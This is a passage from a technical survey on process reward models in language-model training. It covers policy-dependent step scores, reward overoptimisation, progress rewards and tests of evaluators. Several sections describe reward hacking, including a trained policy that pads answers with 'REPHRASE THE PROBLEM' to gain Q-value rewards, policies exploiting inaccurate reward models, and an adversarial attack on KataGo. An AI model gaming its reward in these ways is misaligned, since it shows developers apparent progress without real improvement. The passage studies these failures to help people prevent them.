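with β = 0.05 in most of their experiments. Suppose two scorers have equal weight and give 0.9 and 0.7. Their plain average is 0.80. After the adjustment, the lower score has about 55 times as much weight as the higher one, and the result is about 0.70.

The second adjustment uses no information about the new policy. If all 20 scorers give a step 0.95, the result is 0.95 however weak the new policy is. The adjustment also can't raise a score above the reliability-weighted average, so it would make errors worse for a policy whose chances the scorers underestimate. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction goes in only one direction and that the best value of β varies with the dataset and the policy.

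The method was tested on four sets of visual problems answered by InternVL3-8B, but the original training labels came from the older InternVL2.5 series. In a separate comparison, the network that weights the scorers was trained on rollouts from InternVL3-8B itself, and quantile regression was given the same calibration data.

| Evaluator | Rollouts used to correct it | Brier score (lower is better) | Best-of-16, % right |
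|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | none | 0.209 | 55.0 |
| BetaPRM | none | 0.225 | 55.7 |
| BayesianPRM | older models | 0.173 | 56.5 |
| Quantile regression | policy in use | 0.167 | 56.0 |
| BayesianPRM | policy in use | 0.123 | 56.8 |

In the two BayesianPRM rows, rollouts from the policy in use lowered the Brier score by 29% but raised best-of-16 accuracy by only about 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The new rollouts seem to have mostly corrected scores that were too high or too low by a similar amount for every candidate answer, and such errors don't change which answer best-of-N picks. BetaPRM's scores were no better calibrated than the ordinary PRM's, although it chose slightly better answers.

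Qiao and colleagues used a much weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, to show that PRMs overestimate weak policies. They didn't report how well BayesianPRM corrects the scores for that model, so the experiment that best shows the overestimation doesn't test the correction.

### When the new policy is stronger

Scores from a weaker policy's rollouts are usually too low for a stronger policy. This error in the level of the scores mainly wastes computation. If the score is 0.1 but the stronger policy's true chance of success is 0.5, a developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one right answer will make 29 attempts when 5 would have been enough. The developer is still very likely to get a right answer.

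Ranking errors can do more harm, because a weak policy fails most often after good but demanding steps. In the sum-of-squares example, an evaluator using the weak actor's values would choose the plain list of squares over the algebraic identity. The strong actor would lose little, since it could also finish from the list 90% of the time.

The loss is larger when the easy route rarely works. Suppose a geometry problem has a routine approach and a clever one that requires an unfamiliar theorem. These invented percentages show how often each actor succeeds.

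| First step | Weak actor | Strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine approach | 8% | 20% |
| Clever approach | 2% | 70% |

An evaluator with the weak actor's values ranks the routine approach first. If a search keeps only the highest-scoring step, the strong actor's chance of success is 20% instead of 70%. The evaluator's error is 0.68 for the clever approach and 0.12 for the routine one, so shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't correct both.

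Selecting among finished answers is less vulnerable to this problem than search is. If the strong actor writes complete solutions using both approaches, the evaluator at least has the whole of the clever solution to judge. During a search, the evaluator may discard the clever approach before the actor has completed enough of it to show that it works.

### Moving PRMs between policies in search

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well public PRMs guide policies other than those that generated their training data. It compared best-of-N, beam search and a variant that runs several separate beam searches, with up to 256 samples per problem. The policies included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

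Results depended heavily on the PRM. Search guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM or either of two RLHFlow PRMs gave Llama-3.1-8B lower accuracy on MATH-500 than a simple majority vote. With PRMs from Skywork and Qwen, accuracy improved substantially as the number of samples grew. Search usually did worse than best-of-N with the first group of PRMs and better with the second.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to PRMs scoring unfamiliar policies. In best-of-N, a faulty PRM only affects which finished solution is selected, but in a search its scores also determine which partial solutions the policy continues. If a search keeps a sound partial solution 90% of the time at each of ten steps, that solution survives all ten only 35% of the time.

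The PRMs also differed in their base models and label quality, so the change of policy may not be the main cause. Skywork's training data came from a Llama 2 model and Qwen2-Math models, not from Llama-3.1-8B, yet its PRM guided Llama-3.1-8B well. The Qwen team had used an LLM judge to filter out many wrong labels. Liu and colleagues found that PRMs better at finding errors tended to produce better results in search.

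The two RLHFlow PRMs allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and differ in which solver produced their training data. One was trained on a Mistral model's solutions, averaging 237 tokens, and the other on a DeepSeek model's solutions, averaging 333. With the same policy and problems, searches used nearly twice as many tokens with the DeepSeek-trained PRM. In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a wrong answer, while the other PRM led it to a right one. Each PRM seems to have learned its solver's typical solution length and then steered a different policy toward that length.

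Liu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 policies of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Search worked better than best-of-N for the small policies and worse for the large ones. We would expect this if PRMs discard steps that only a strong policy can use. Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a strong policy doesn't need help choosing each step. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

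They did find that a 7-billion-parameter PRM could guide a 72-billion-parameter policy to strong results. But the relevant comparison is between the policy and the model that labeled the PRM's training data. If the PRM was Qwen's, its labels came partly from rollouts by a 72-billion-parameter model and partly from a judge of the same size. A small evaluator can learn a strong policy's chances of success from that policy's rollouts. A better test would train the PRM on labels from a weak completer and use it to guide a strong policy.

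### When the policy changes during training

A policy changes with every training update, so a fixed evaluator gradually falls out of date. How much this matters depends on what the training algorithm uses the evaluator for.

#### Critics that lag behind

A critic's estimates can fall behind when the policy improves quickly. Suppose the policy's chance of solving a problem has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, but the critic still predicts 0.3. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the reward as a baseline, so a success counts as +0.7 when it should count as +0.4, and a failure counts as −0.3 when it should count as −0.6.

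This does less harm than it may seem to. The gradients of a policy's log-probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, always sum to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

Subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. An outdated baseline makes individual updates noisier and may slow training, but its errors don't push the policy in a wrong direction on average.

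Outdated critic values can mislead the policy when the algorithm uses the critic to judge where a step leads, instead of waiting for the final result. Suppose a demanding step leads to a position from which the old policy succeeded 20% of the time and the new one succeeds 80% of the time. An easier step leads to a position from which the success rate has risen only from 50% to 60%. A critic with the old values gives the easier step a higher score, so the policy learns to avoid the better step just after becoming able to use it.

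More frequent updates reduce this lag, as do GRPO and V0, which rely on the policy's recent results instead of a continually retrained critic.

#### Reward models fitted to the starting policy

Chatbot training often begins with pairs of answers from a starting policy. People choose the better answer in each pair, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy then trains to raise the reward model's scores. The policy's answers gradually become unlike those in the original pairs. Its scores can keep rising while people's opinion of its answers stays the same or gets worse, a problem called overoptimisation.

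The first part of the error grows because the reward model has to judge answers that it wasn't fitted to. The second part is zero if people judge a finished answer by its content, because the score it should get is then the same whichever policy wrote it.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited data from the starting policy may not solve this if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. The best approximation of those preferences for the starting policy's answers may then differ from the best one for the new policy's.

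Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a straight-line relation between length and quality. If the starting policy mostly writes between 50 and 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward. The policy learns to write longer answers, and at 400 words its score is still rising although its answers are getting worse. More comparisons between short answers would only make the upward slope more certain.

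#### Importance weighting

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by retraining the reward model on the original comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If $a_w$ is the answer people preferred, $a_l$ the other answer, *s* the prompt, π₁ the starting policy and πᵢ the current one, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}$$

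If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. In the example about length, the few answers over 200 words would count for more, and the line would begin to tilt downwards. The method needs no new answers or human labels, but it can't help if the original data contains no long answers.

The weights can also become extreme. If a policy has become 5% more likely to write each token of a 100-token answer, it is about 130 times as likely to write the whole answer. If the same is true of both answers in a pair, the weight is about 17,000, and a handful of pairs could determine what the reward model learns. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess error that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. One term of the bound is inversely proportional to the square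 root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, keeping that term the same takes four times as much data.

Statisticians often make such weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces 17,000 to about 130. The estimate becomes more stable but no longer fully corrects for the change of policy.

In principle, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update. Since that would take too much computation, Ackermann and colleagues alternate between retraining the reward model and updating the policy several times. They tested this on summarisation and a chatbot task, where it did significantly better than ordinary training with a fixed reward model, and better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also beat two earlier methods that try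 to correct for the same shift. They show theoretically that the reward model's error approaches the lowest possible for the current policy as the data grows, but not that training will find the best policy.

The same weights wouldn't be enough for a PRM trained on rollouts. They would leave the labels unchanged, as with Deep COACH's stored feedback, so each label would still record how often the old policy finished the solution. A developer would also have to reweight the completions behind each label by how likely the new policy is to write them. Because completions are often long, these weights would vary enormously, and fresh rollouts from the new policy would usually be more reliable.

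### KataGo and an unfamiliar opponent

In a game, a player's chance of winning also depends on the opponent's policy. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its estimate of who will win therefore reflects games in which both sides play like KataGo.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, first released in 2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in general. Its most effective method was to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo's estimates showed it as almost certain to win until shortly before the capture, when it was too late to save the stones.

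Both parts of the error could explain this. An opponent that played like KataGo would probably miss the capture too, so a high estimate might have been roughly right for the games KataGo trained on, but it was badly wrong against an opponent that could make the capture. KataGo looks ahead before it moves, but its own policy guides which replies it searches, so it can still miss the threat. However, the attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out. That suggests a more general difficulty with judging ring-shaped groups, not only a mistaken assumption about how the opponent will play.

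Training KataGo on examples of the attack helped it resist the original opponent, but not new ones trained against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-built positions from the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three defended programs, mostly with new variations on the ring.

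## When training on policy-relative scores works and when it fails

A developer training a policy to reach right answers may not need to know whether each step is correct. The step scores only have to push the policy towards right answers, and scores that depend on an actor can do that even if the actor performs poorly. This is the strongest objection to treating that dependence as a defect.

### Progress adds up to the outcome

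Take a written solution with *H* steps and a single reward, *R*, for the final answer. Choose any fixed policy μ and score every step by its progress under μ. With $s_h$ for the solution before step $a_h$, each step's progress is the difference between two consecutive values of $V^\mu$, the last of which is simply *R*. The total progress is therefore

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = \big[V^\mu(s_2)-V^\mu(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[R - V^\mu(s_H)\big] = R - V^\mu(s_1)$$

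The values in between each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the outcome minus μ's chance of success before any steps are taken. The policy in training can't change that chance, so the policy with the highest average total progress also succeeds most often.

In the sum-of-squares example, the weak actor starts with a 0.24 chance of reaching the right answer. If we use this actor as μ, step A earns −0.14 because it lowers that chance to 0.10. A solver that continues from step A to the right answer then earns +0.90, for a total of 0.76. A solver that succeeds from step B earns +0.36 and then +0.40, which also totals 0.76. The low score for step A therefore doesn't reduce the total for a solver that can finish. Every failed solution totals −0.24.

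When the environment is partly random, as it is for an agent browsing the web, the terms cancel only on average. Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma (2002) covers this case. If *J* is a policy's average total reward, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

Here the strong actor π takes the steps and the weak actor μ supplies the scores. π succeeds 88.3% of the time and μ 24%, so π's solutions average 0.643 in progress measured under μ.

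An older result explains why this works. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a developer can add rewards for moving from state *s* to state *s′* without changing which policies are best, if the added reward has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended. This is called potential-based shaping. With no discounting and $\Phi = V^\mu$, the outcome reward plus the added rewards is exactly the progress under μ.

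The best policy stays the same for any function Φ, even one that assigns random numbers to partial solutions, so this guarantee is no evidence that the scores measure anything about the steps. An evaluator that judged only the actor's competence would give every partial solution the same potential. Progress would then be zero until the last step, and the policy would learn only from the outcome.

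### Why Q-values don't have the same guarantee

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, extended the result to learned scores. They proved that if a reward model approximates the advantage of any policy μ, a second policy that comes close to maximising the total of those rewards also comes close to the best possible result on the real task. The possible loss grows with the estimation error, the number of steps, and how poorly the data behind the estimates covers the states that policies can reach. For language models the last factor could be very large, because a policy in training may start to write solutions unlike any in the data.

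They also showed that the result fails for Q-values, using a task with two decisions. The first decision leads to position *b* or *c*. The second earns 1 or 0 at *b*, and 2/3 or 1/2 at *c*. The best policy goes to *b* and collects 1. Suppose a policy μ goes to *b* but always makes the worse second choice, so it would get 0 from *b* and 1/2 from *c*.

| Route, with the better second choice | Real reward | Total of μ's Q-values | Total of μ's advantages |
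|---|---|---|---|
| Through *b* | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through *c* | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained to maximise the total of μ's Q-values goes through *c* and loses a third of the available reward. This total counts the prospects at *c* twice, once on arrival and again when the policy collects the reward. Summing μ's advantages instead gives the real reward, because μ's own result is 0.

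The same double counting rewards padding. Suppose μ succeeds 90% of the time from a question and from any restatement of it. Ten restatements have Q-values that total 9.0, while a good four-step solution with success probabilities of 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 totals 3.85. Scoring each step by progress, the change in success probability, gives the restatements a total of 0 and the solution 0.10.

Setlur and colleagues saw something similar in training. When they added a prover's Q-values to the reward, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In the four examples they print, it then rushes through the whole problem in one run-on step, and only one of the four answers is right. They attribute this to noise rather than double counting. A step's Q-value and its advantage differ by an amount that depends only on the state, so an ideal update that tried every possible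 step would be the same with either. But with a limited sample of steps, the positive reward for an empty step trapped the policy in a poor solution.

Q-values can work as rewards. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM learned from rollout labels and raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH. But such gains aren't guaranteed, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie call using Q-values as rewards theoretically incorrect.

### Process advantage verifiers

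Setlur and colleagues call a model that predicts progress under a prover a process advantage verifier (PAV). They combine its score with the policy's own chance of success, so that the weight on each step in training is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a)$$

where π is the policy in training, μ is the prover and α sets the prover's influence.

This formula credits a step with its own progress but not with the progress of later steps, and the difference is important. If each step also got credit for all the progress that followed, the terms would cancel as before and the weight would average out to

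$$(1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\, V^\mu(s)$$

The last term depends only on the state, so it doesn't affect the average update. The policy would learn in the same direction as from the outcome alone, whichever prover the developer chose. A prover can change what the policy learns on average only because the formula leaves out later progress, but with that omission the guarantee about the best policy no longer holds.

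Suppose the strong actor is in training with the weak actor as its prover and α = 0.5. Step A gets 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.88 and step B gets 0.90 + 0.18 = 1.08. Training then favours step B, although the strong actor does better from step A. The same happens for any α above 0.1. In the geometry example, the weak actor favours the routine approach by only 0.06 and the strong actor favours the clever one by 0.50, so α would have to exceed 8 before training favoured the routine approach.

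On average, using the policy as its own prover only acts like a larger learning rate, because $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$ equals $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$ minus a term that depends only on the state.

### Choosing a prover

A prover's progress is close to zero everywhere if it is so weak that it fails after nearly every step, or so strong that it succeeds after nearly every step. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the range between these extremes with best-of-*K* provers built from the policy. If the policy succeeds from a step with probability *Q*, and a perfect checker picks from *K* attempts, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Here are the results for two steps from which the policy succeeds 5% and 20% of the time.

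| Attempts, K | Prover's success, worse step | Prover's success, better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

While the chances are small, the difference grows almost in proportion to *K*. It shrinks again once the prover can succeed from either step.

#### The theorem on complementary provers

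A large difference isn't enough, because the prover might favour the wrong steps. Setlur and colleagues state a theorem that combines the two requirements. It says that one small update improves the policy by at least an amount proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover clearly distinguishes between the steps that π takes. The other term measures agreement, and is negative when the prover favours steps that are bad for π. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes π's steps well without disagreeing with π too much. A complementary prover can be weaker than the policy it helps train.

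The variance term promises too much, however. Suppose a policy finishes only one time in a thousand even after a good first step, while the prover always does. The prover distinguishes good first steps from bad ones very clearly, so the variance is large. But the policy nearly always fails whichever step it takes, so one small update can barely raise its success rate. The term comes from a sign error in the proof. Applying the performance difference lemma directly shows that a small update improves the policy by an amount proportional to

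$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\pi(s,a)^2\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

so the prover's immediate contribution comes only through agreement. Agreement is a covariance, which is the correlation between the two sets of advantages multiplied by the spread of each. Setlur and colleagues' advice therefore survives in a stricter form: a prover has to distinguish the steps and also rank them roughly as the policy's own results would. Some of the benefit may come later, since a policy that has learned to take good first steps gets more chances to learn how to finish.

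#### A test with exact advantages

Setlur and colleagues first tried provers on a toy task, in which a small network was rewarded only if its string of ten symbols contained a complete hidden sequence of five. They estimated each advantage from more than 100 rollouts, so errors in a learned verifier couldn't affect the result. With a good prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 updates, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Only provers of middling strength helped, those between 8 and 15 on a scale where the solver that produced the policy's training examples was at 5.

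### Results in search and training

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH problems. Each verifier was a 9-billion-parameter model trained on over 300,000 partial solutions, each with 20 completions.

In beam search, best-of-4 was the best prover for the 2-billion-parameter model at every beam size, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the three models themselves served as provers, the 2-billion model did best with the 9-billion one, and the 9-billion model with the 27-billion one. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion prover than with itself, which fits the argument that a prover can be too strong, but that comparison used a single beam size.

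Search with a best-of-4 prover was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. It was also 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient according to the paper's summary, or 5 to 10 times according to its results section. Part of the gain comes from searching during the solution instead of choosing among finished solutions, but the method was also 8 times as efficient as a beam search that ranked steps by $Q^\pi$ alone.

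Setlur and colleagues calculate the best-of-4 prover's success probability from $Q^\pi$ with the formula above, so the prover adds no information to the policy's own scores. The advantage over plain $Q^\pi$ must therefore come from using those scores differently, by giving some weight to how much each step changed them. The combined score also predicted the final outcome better than the learned $Q^\pi$ did. No score could predict the policy's outcome better than its exact success probability, so the combination probably corrects some of the errors in the learned $Q^\pi$.

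The researchers trained the two smaller models with PAV rewards and, separately, with outcome rewards. The PAV-trained policies were over 7% more accurate and matched the accuracy of the outcome-trained policies in about a sixth of the steps. They also produced more varied solutions. When the researchers sampled 64 or more solutions per problem, the smaller outcome-trained policy was less likely than the original fine-tuned model to produce a correct one, while the PAV-trained policy was more likely than either. Earlier attempts to train with automatically labelled PRMs had gained only 1% to 2% over outcome rewards.

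The smallest model was the best prover for both policies. Both policies outperformed their provers within a few updates, yet the fixed verifiers kept helping. Unlike an old evaluator used to forecast a new policy's success, a PAV only has to predict the prover's success, though it still has to score text that the new policy writes.

### Work that builds on progress rewards

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* compared Setlur and colleagues' combined score with plain rollout labels on the same 80,000 solutions, using a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters as the prover. The PRM trained on the combined labels scored 49.6 instead of 38.8 on PRMBench, a test of finding faulty steps, and about 30% higher on ProcessBench. When the PRM chose among finished answers, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.4% to 47.2%. Producing the combined labels took 17% more time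 and 2.4 times as much generated text.

Progress labels can therefore help a PRM find errors as well as reach right answers. This is probably because a mistake tends to lower the chance of success at the step where it occurs, whereas a plain success probability also stays low at every later step. The study's own labels, which need no rollouts, reached 58.8 on PRMBench with 2% of the generated text. The study didn't use any of these PRMs to train a policy.

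*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested progress scores in training, but obtained them from a general-purpose verifier instead of a prover's rollouts. The verifier scores the attempt so far from 0 to 1, and a developer uses this score to supplement the task's own reward. Policies then needed fewer training steps than with the task's reward alone. Potential-based shaping guarantees that rewarding changes in such a score leaves the optimal policy the same, whatever the score measures. This guarantee doesn't apply to rewarding the score itself at every step, which would bring back the incentive to pad attempts with extra steps.

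### Reward models as teachers

A reward model can score answers correctly, regardless of who wrote them, and one policy can still learn much more from those scores than another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced this to reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to write. A reward model that gives a policy's likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but the policy will learn very little from such small differences.

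Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. For a policy that writes the excellent answer 30% of the time, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For a policy that writes it 0.1% of the time, the variance is about 0.001, and the lower bound on training time is six times as high. A reward model that favoured a different excellent answer could work better for the second policy. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that the best reward model can differ between two starting policies with the same average quality.

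Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, to score highly on a strong reward model that stood in for human judgement. They fitted weaker reward models to the strong model's preferences, varying the proportion of answers written by Pythia. They also made a version of the strong model that kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together. All rewards were on a common scale.

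| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted only to other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Strong reward model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Strong reward model, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, a fitted reward model raised the true reward faster than the strong model that defined that reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The comparison included very few reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately compressed one. Accuracy mattered more with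 longer training, when gains from the fitted models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

In a second experiment with public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the best reward model to train on varied from policy to policy. High variance alone didn't make a reward model good to train on. One inaccurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its scores the most, without a matching gain in the true reward.

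*RewardBench 2* also found that a reward model's usefulness depends on the model being trained. It used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Reward models from the same lineage as the policy gave about equally good results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause these failures. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse.

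The benchmark score predicted best-of-N performance much better. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers from the same Tulu model, it correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. Razin and colleagues' theory explains part of this contrast, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. *RewardBench 2* didn't measure reward variance, so it's unclear whether low variance is why training with the unrelated reward models worked poorly.

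### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee for progress rewards is about the best policy, but training may be too slow to find that policy or may stop at a worse one. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie holds both for a prover that always succeeds and for one that always fails, although neither gives useful guidance about individual steps.

Training on policy-relative scores also works only if the developer keeps the negative scores. If the developer rewards progress but doesn't penalize setbacks, a policy could make a mistake that lowers the prover's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, correct it, and receive 0.6 for the correction. When negative scores are kept, the −0.6 for the mistake cancels this reward.

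Errors in a learned verifier also cancel if the developer computes progress as the difference between consecutive scores, adds it up over the whole solution, and uses the real outcome as the last score. Otherwise the policy learns to write endings that the verifier rates highly. Setlur and colleagues' formula credits each step only for its own progress, so an error at any step can affect what the policy learns.

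Even a perfect progress reward doesn't require valid reasoning. A solution that reaches 2,870 through two offsetting errors earns 0.76 under the weak prover, the same as a flawless one. The zero-sum cancellation that makes any prover acceptable also removes any lasting penalty for a false step. Setlur and colleagues judged their trained policies by final answers, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became more reliable. A developer who needs sound proofs would have to make validity part of the outcome, for example by giving *R* = 1 only to proofs that pass a formal checker.

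## Tests that separate judging the step from judging the actor

Anyone who needs valid reasoning as well as right answers has to find out whether an evaluator checks steps or forecasts results. The tests below focus on cases where the two kinds of evaluator would give different scores. Researchers have run versions of four of them: ranking within each actor, swaps of name or style, calibration by actor, and evaluation on held-out actors. Conflict sets, the regression and the crossed design are proposals that combine known methods, though someone may have run something similar under another name.

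### Conflict sets

The most direct test uses valid steps with a low probability of success and invalid steps with a high one. It needs experts or a proof checker to label validity, and rollouts from the policy that labelled the evaluator's training data to estimate the probability of success.

1. Collect steps up to and including the first mistake in each solution, since validity becomes unclear after that.
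2. Sample 64 completions from each step with the labelling policy.
3. Keep the valid steps from which it succeeds less than 20% of the time, and the invalid steps from which it succeeds more than 60% of the time.
4. Sample 64 fresh completions from the steps you kept, and drop any that no longer qualify.
5. Compute the AUC of the evaluator's scores, treating valid steps as the ones that should score higher.

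An evaluator that judged validity perfectly would get an AUC of 1, while one that gave the labelling policy's exact success probabilities would get 0, because every invalid step has a better chance of success than every valid one. With 100 valid and 100 invalid steps, the standard error is about 0.04 when the true AUC is 0.5, so these results are easy to tell apart. The noise-aware study's two examples, the step that treats 481 as prime and the correct conversion from base 3, would probably both qualify for the set. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels ranked the invalid step above the valid one.

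Fresh completions matter because some steps enter the set by chance. A step with a true success rate of 50% has a 3.5% chance of succeeding at most once in 8 rollouts, so a pool of 10,000 such steps would produce about 350 false conflicts.

An AUC near 0.5 could mean that the evaluator mixes the two standards or that it doesn't follow the mathematics, since the valid steps that a policy rarely finishes are often difficult. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models checking an answer tend to solve the problem themselves and compare. On hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. An evaluator like that would do badly on a conflict set because of its own limits, regardless of the labelling policy's ability.

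### A regression on validity and success

Conflict sets discard most of the steps. A regression keeps them all and estimates how much each quantity contributes to the score:

$$r_i = \alpha + \beta_v v_i + \beta_1 q_i^{\pi_1} + \beta_2 q_i^{\pi_2} + \varepsilon_i$$

$r_i$ is the evaluator's score for step *i*, $v_i$ is 1 if the step is valid and 0 if not, π₁ is the labelling policy, and π₂ is a policy with different strengths. Only $\beta_v$ would differ from zero if the evaluator scored validity alone, and only $\beta_1$ would if it predicted the labelling policy's success instead.

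A simpler version is to check whether the scores of valid steps rise with π₁'s success rate. If they do, the evaluator isn't judging validity alone. But the cause could be general difficulty, because a step that is hard to finish from may also be hard to check. General difficulty should also lower π₂'s success rate. So if scores still rise with π₁'s rate among valid steps from which π₂ succeeds equally often, the evaluator has probably learned something particular to π₁. If the evaluator can solve problems itself, the regression should also include its own success rate.

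When success rates are measured with noise, an evaluator that only predicts success can appear to judge validity. Suppose the labelling policy succeeds from valid steps 70% of the time on average and from invalid ones 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group. An evaluator that gives the policy's exact success probability should have a validity coefficient of zero. But regressing its scores on validity and measured success rates would give a coefficient of 0.14 with 8 rollouts per step and 0.02 with 64. The coefficient is positive because validity helps predict the true success rate when the measured one is noisy.

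Qiao and colleagues came closest to running this test when they compared a PRM's scores with a weaker policy's success rates and found the scores too high. They also checked the PRM against labels from the kind of policy it had trained on. In that comparison, the errors centred on zero for held-out problems from one training dataset but were much larger on a geometry dataset they had left out. The two comparisons differed in both the problems and the policy completing the solutions. Running both policies from the same steps would isolate the effect of the policy.

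### Ranking within each actor

This test uses several actors' answers to the same questions, each labeled right or wrong. It computes the evaluator's AUC for all the answers together, then for each actor separately. It then replaces every score with that actor's average score and recomputes the pooled AUC, which shows how well the evaluator would do if it scored answers only by who wrote them. The author-only evaluator in the earlier two-author example gets 0.81 on the pooled answers and 0.50 within each author's work.

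A drop from the pooled figure to the per-actor figures doesn't prove that the evaluator relies on the author, because answers by one actor are usually closer in quality. Feng and colleagues confirmed this for their single-model answers using a reward model's scores, but a reward model may itself rely partly on the author, a problem that right-or-wrong labels avoid.

A high AUC within one actor's work can also mislead. Suppose an actor answers equal numbers of two kinds of question, and gets 90% of one kind and 30% of the other right. An evaluator that distinguished the two kinds by reading only the question would have an AUC of 0.81 for that actor, but it couldn't choose between two answers to the same question. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a within-policy AUC of this kind, because V0 makes its forecast before the policy writes anything. That suits V0's purpose, but for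 best-of-N, a developer should compute the AUC among one actor's answers to the same question.

### Swapping the name or the wording

A swap keeps the content of a step the same and changes who seems to have written it. The simplest kind changes only the stated name. When Khullar and colleagues did this with code, a monitor's ratings changed little. The name should make no difference if the evaluator is meant to judge validity, but it should affect the score if the evaluator is meant to forecast whether the named actor will finish the task.

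Changing the wording is a harder test, because style can reveal an unnamed author. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) added redundant restatements to solutions, reordered independent steps, and inserted phrases such as "clearly", none of which should affect correctness. It tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions. Reordering raised the scores of Math-Shepherd's PRM by more than 10% in about a third of the solutions, and lowered their correlation with correctness from 0.38 to about 0.23. Qwen's PRM was most sensitive to restatements, which raised its scores by more than 10% in 48% of solutions.

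Both measures are useful, since a swap can raise every score without changing the ranking.

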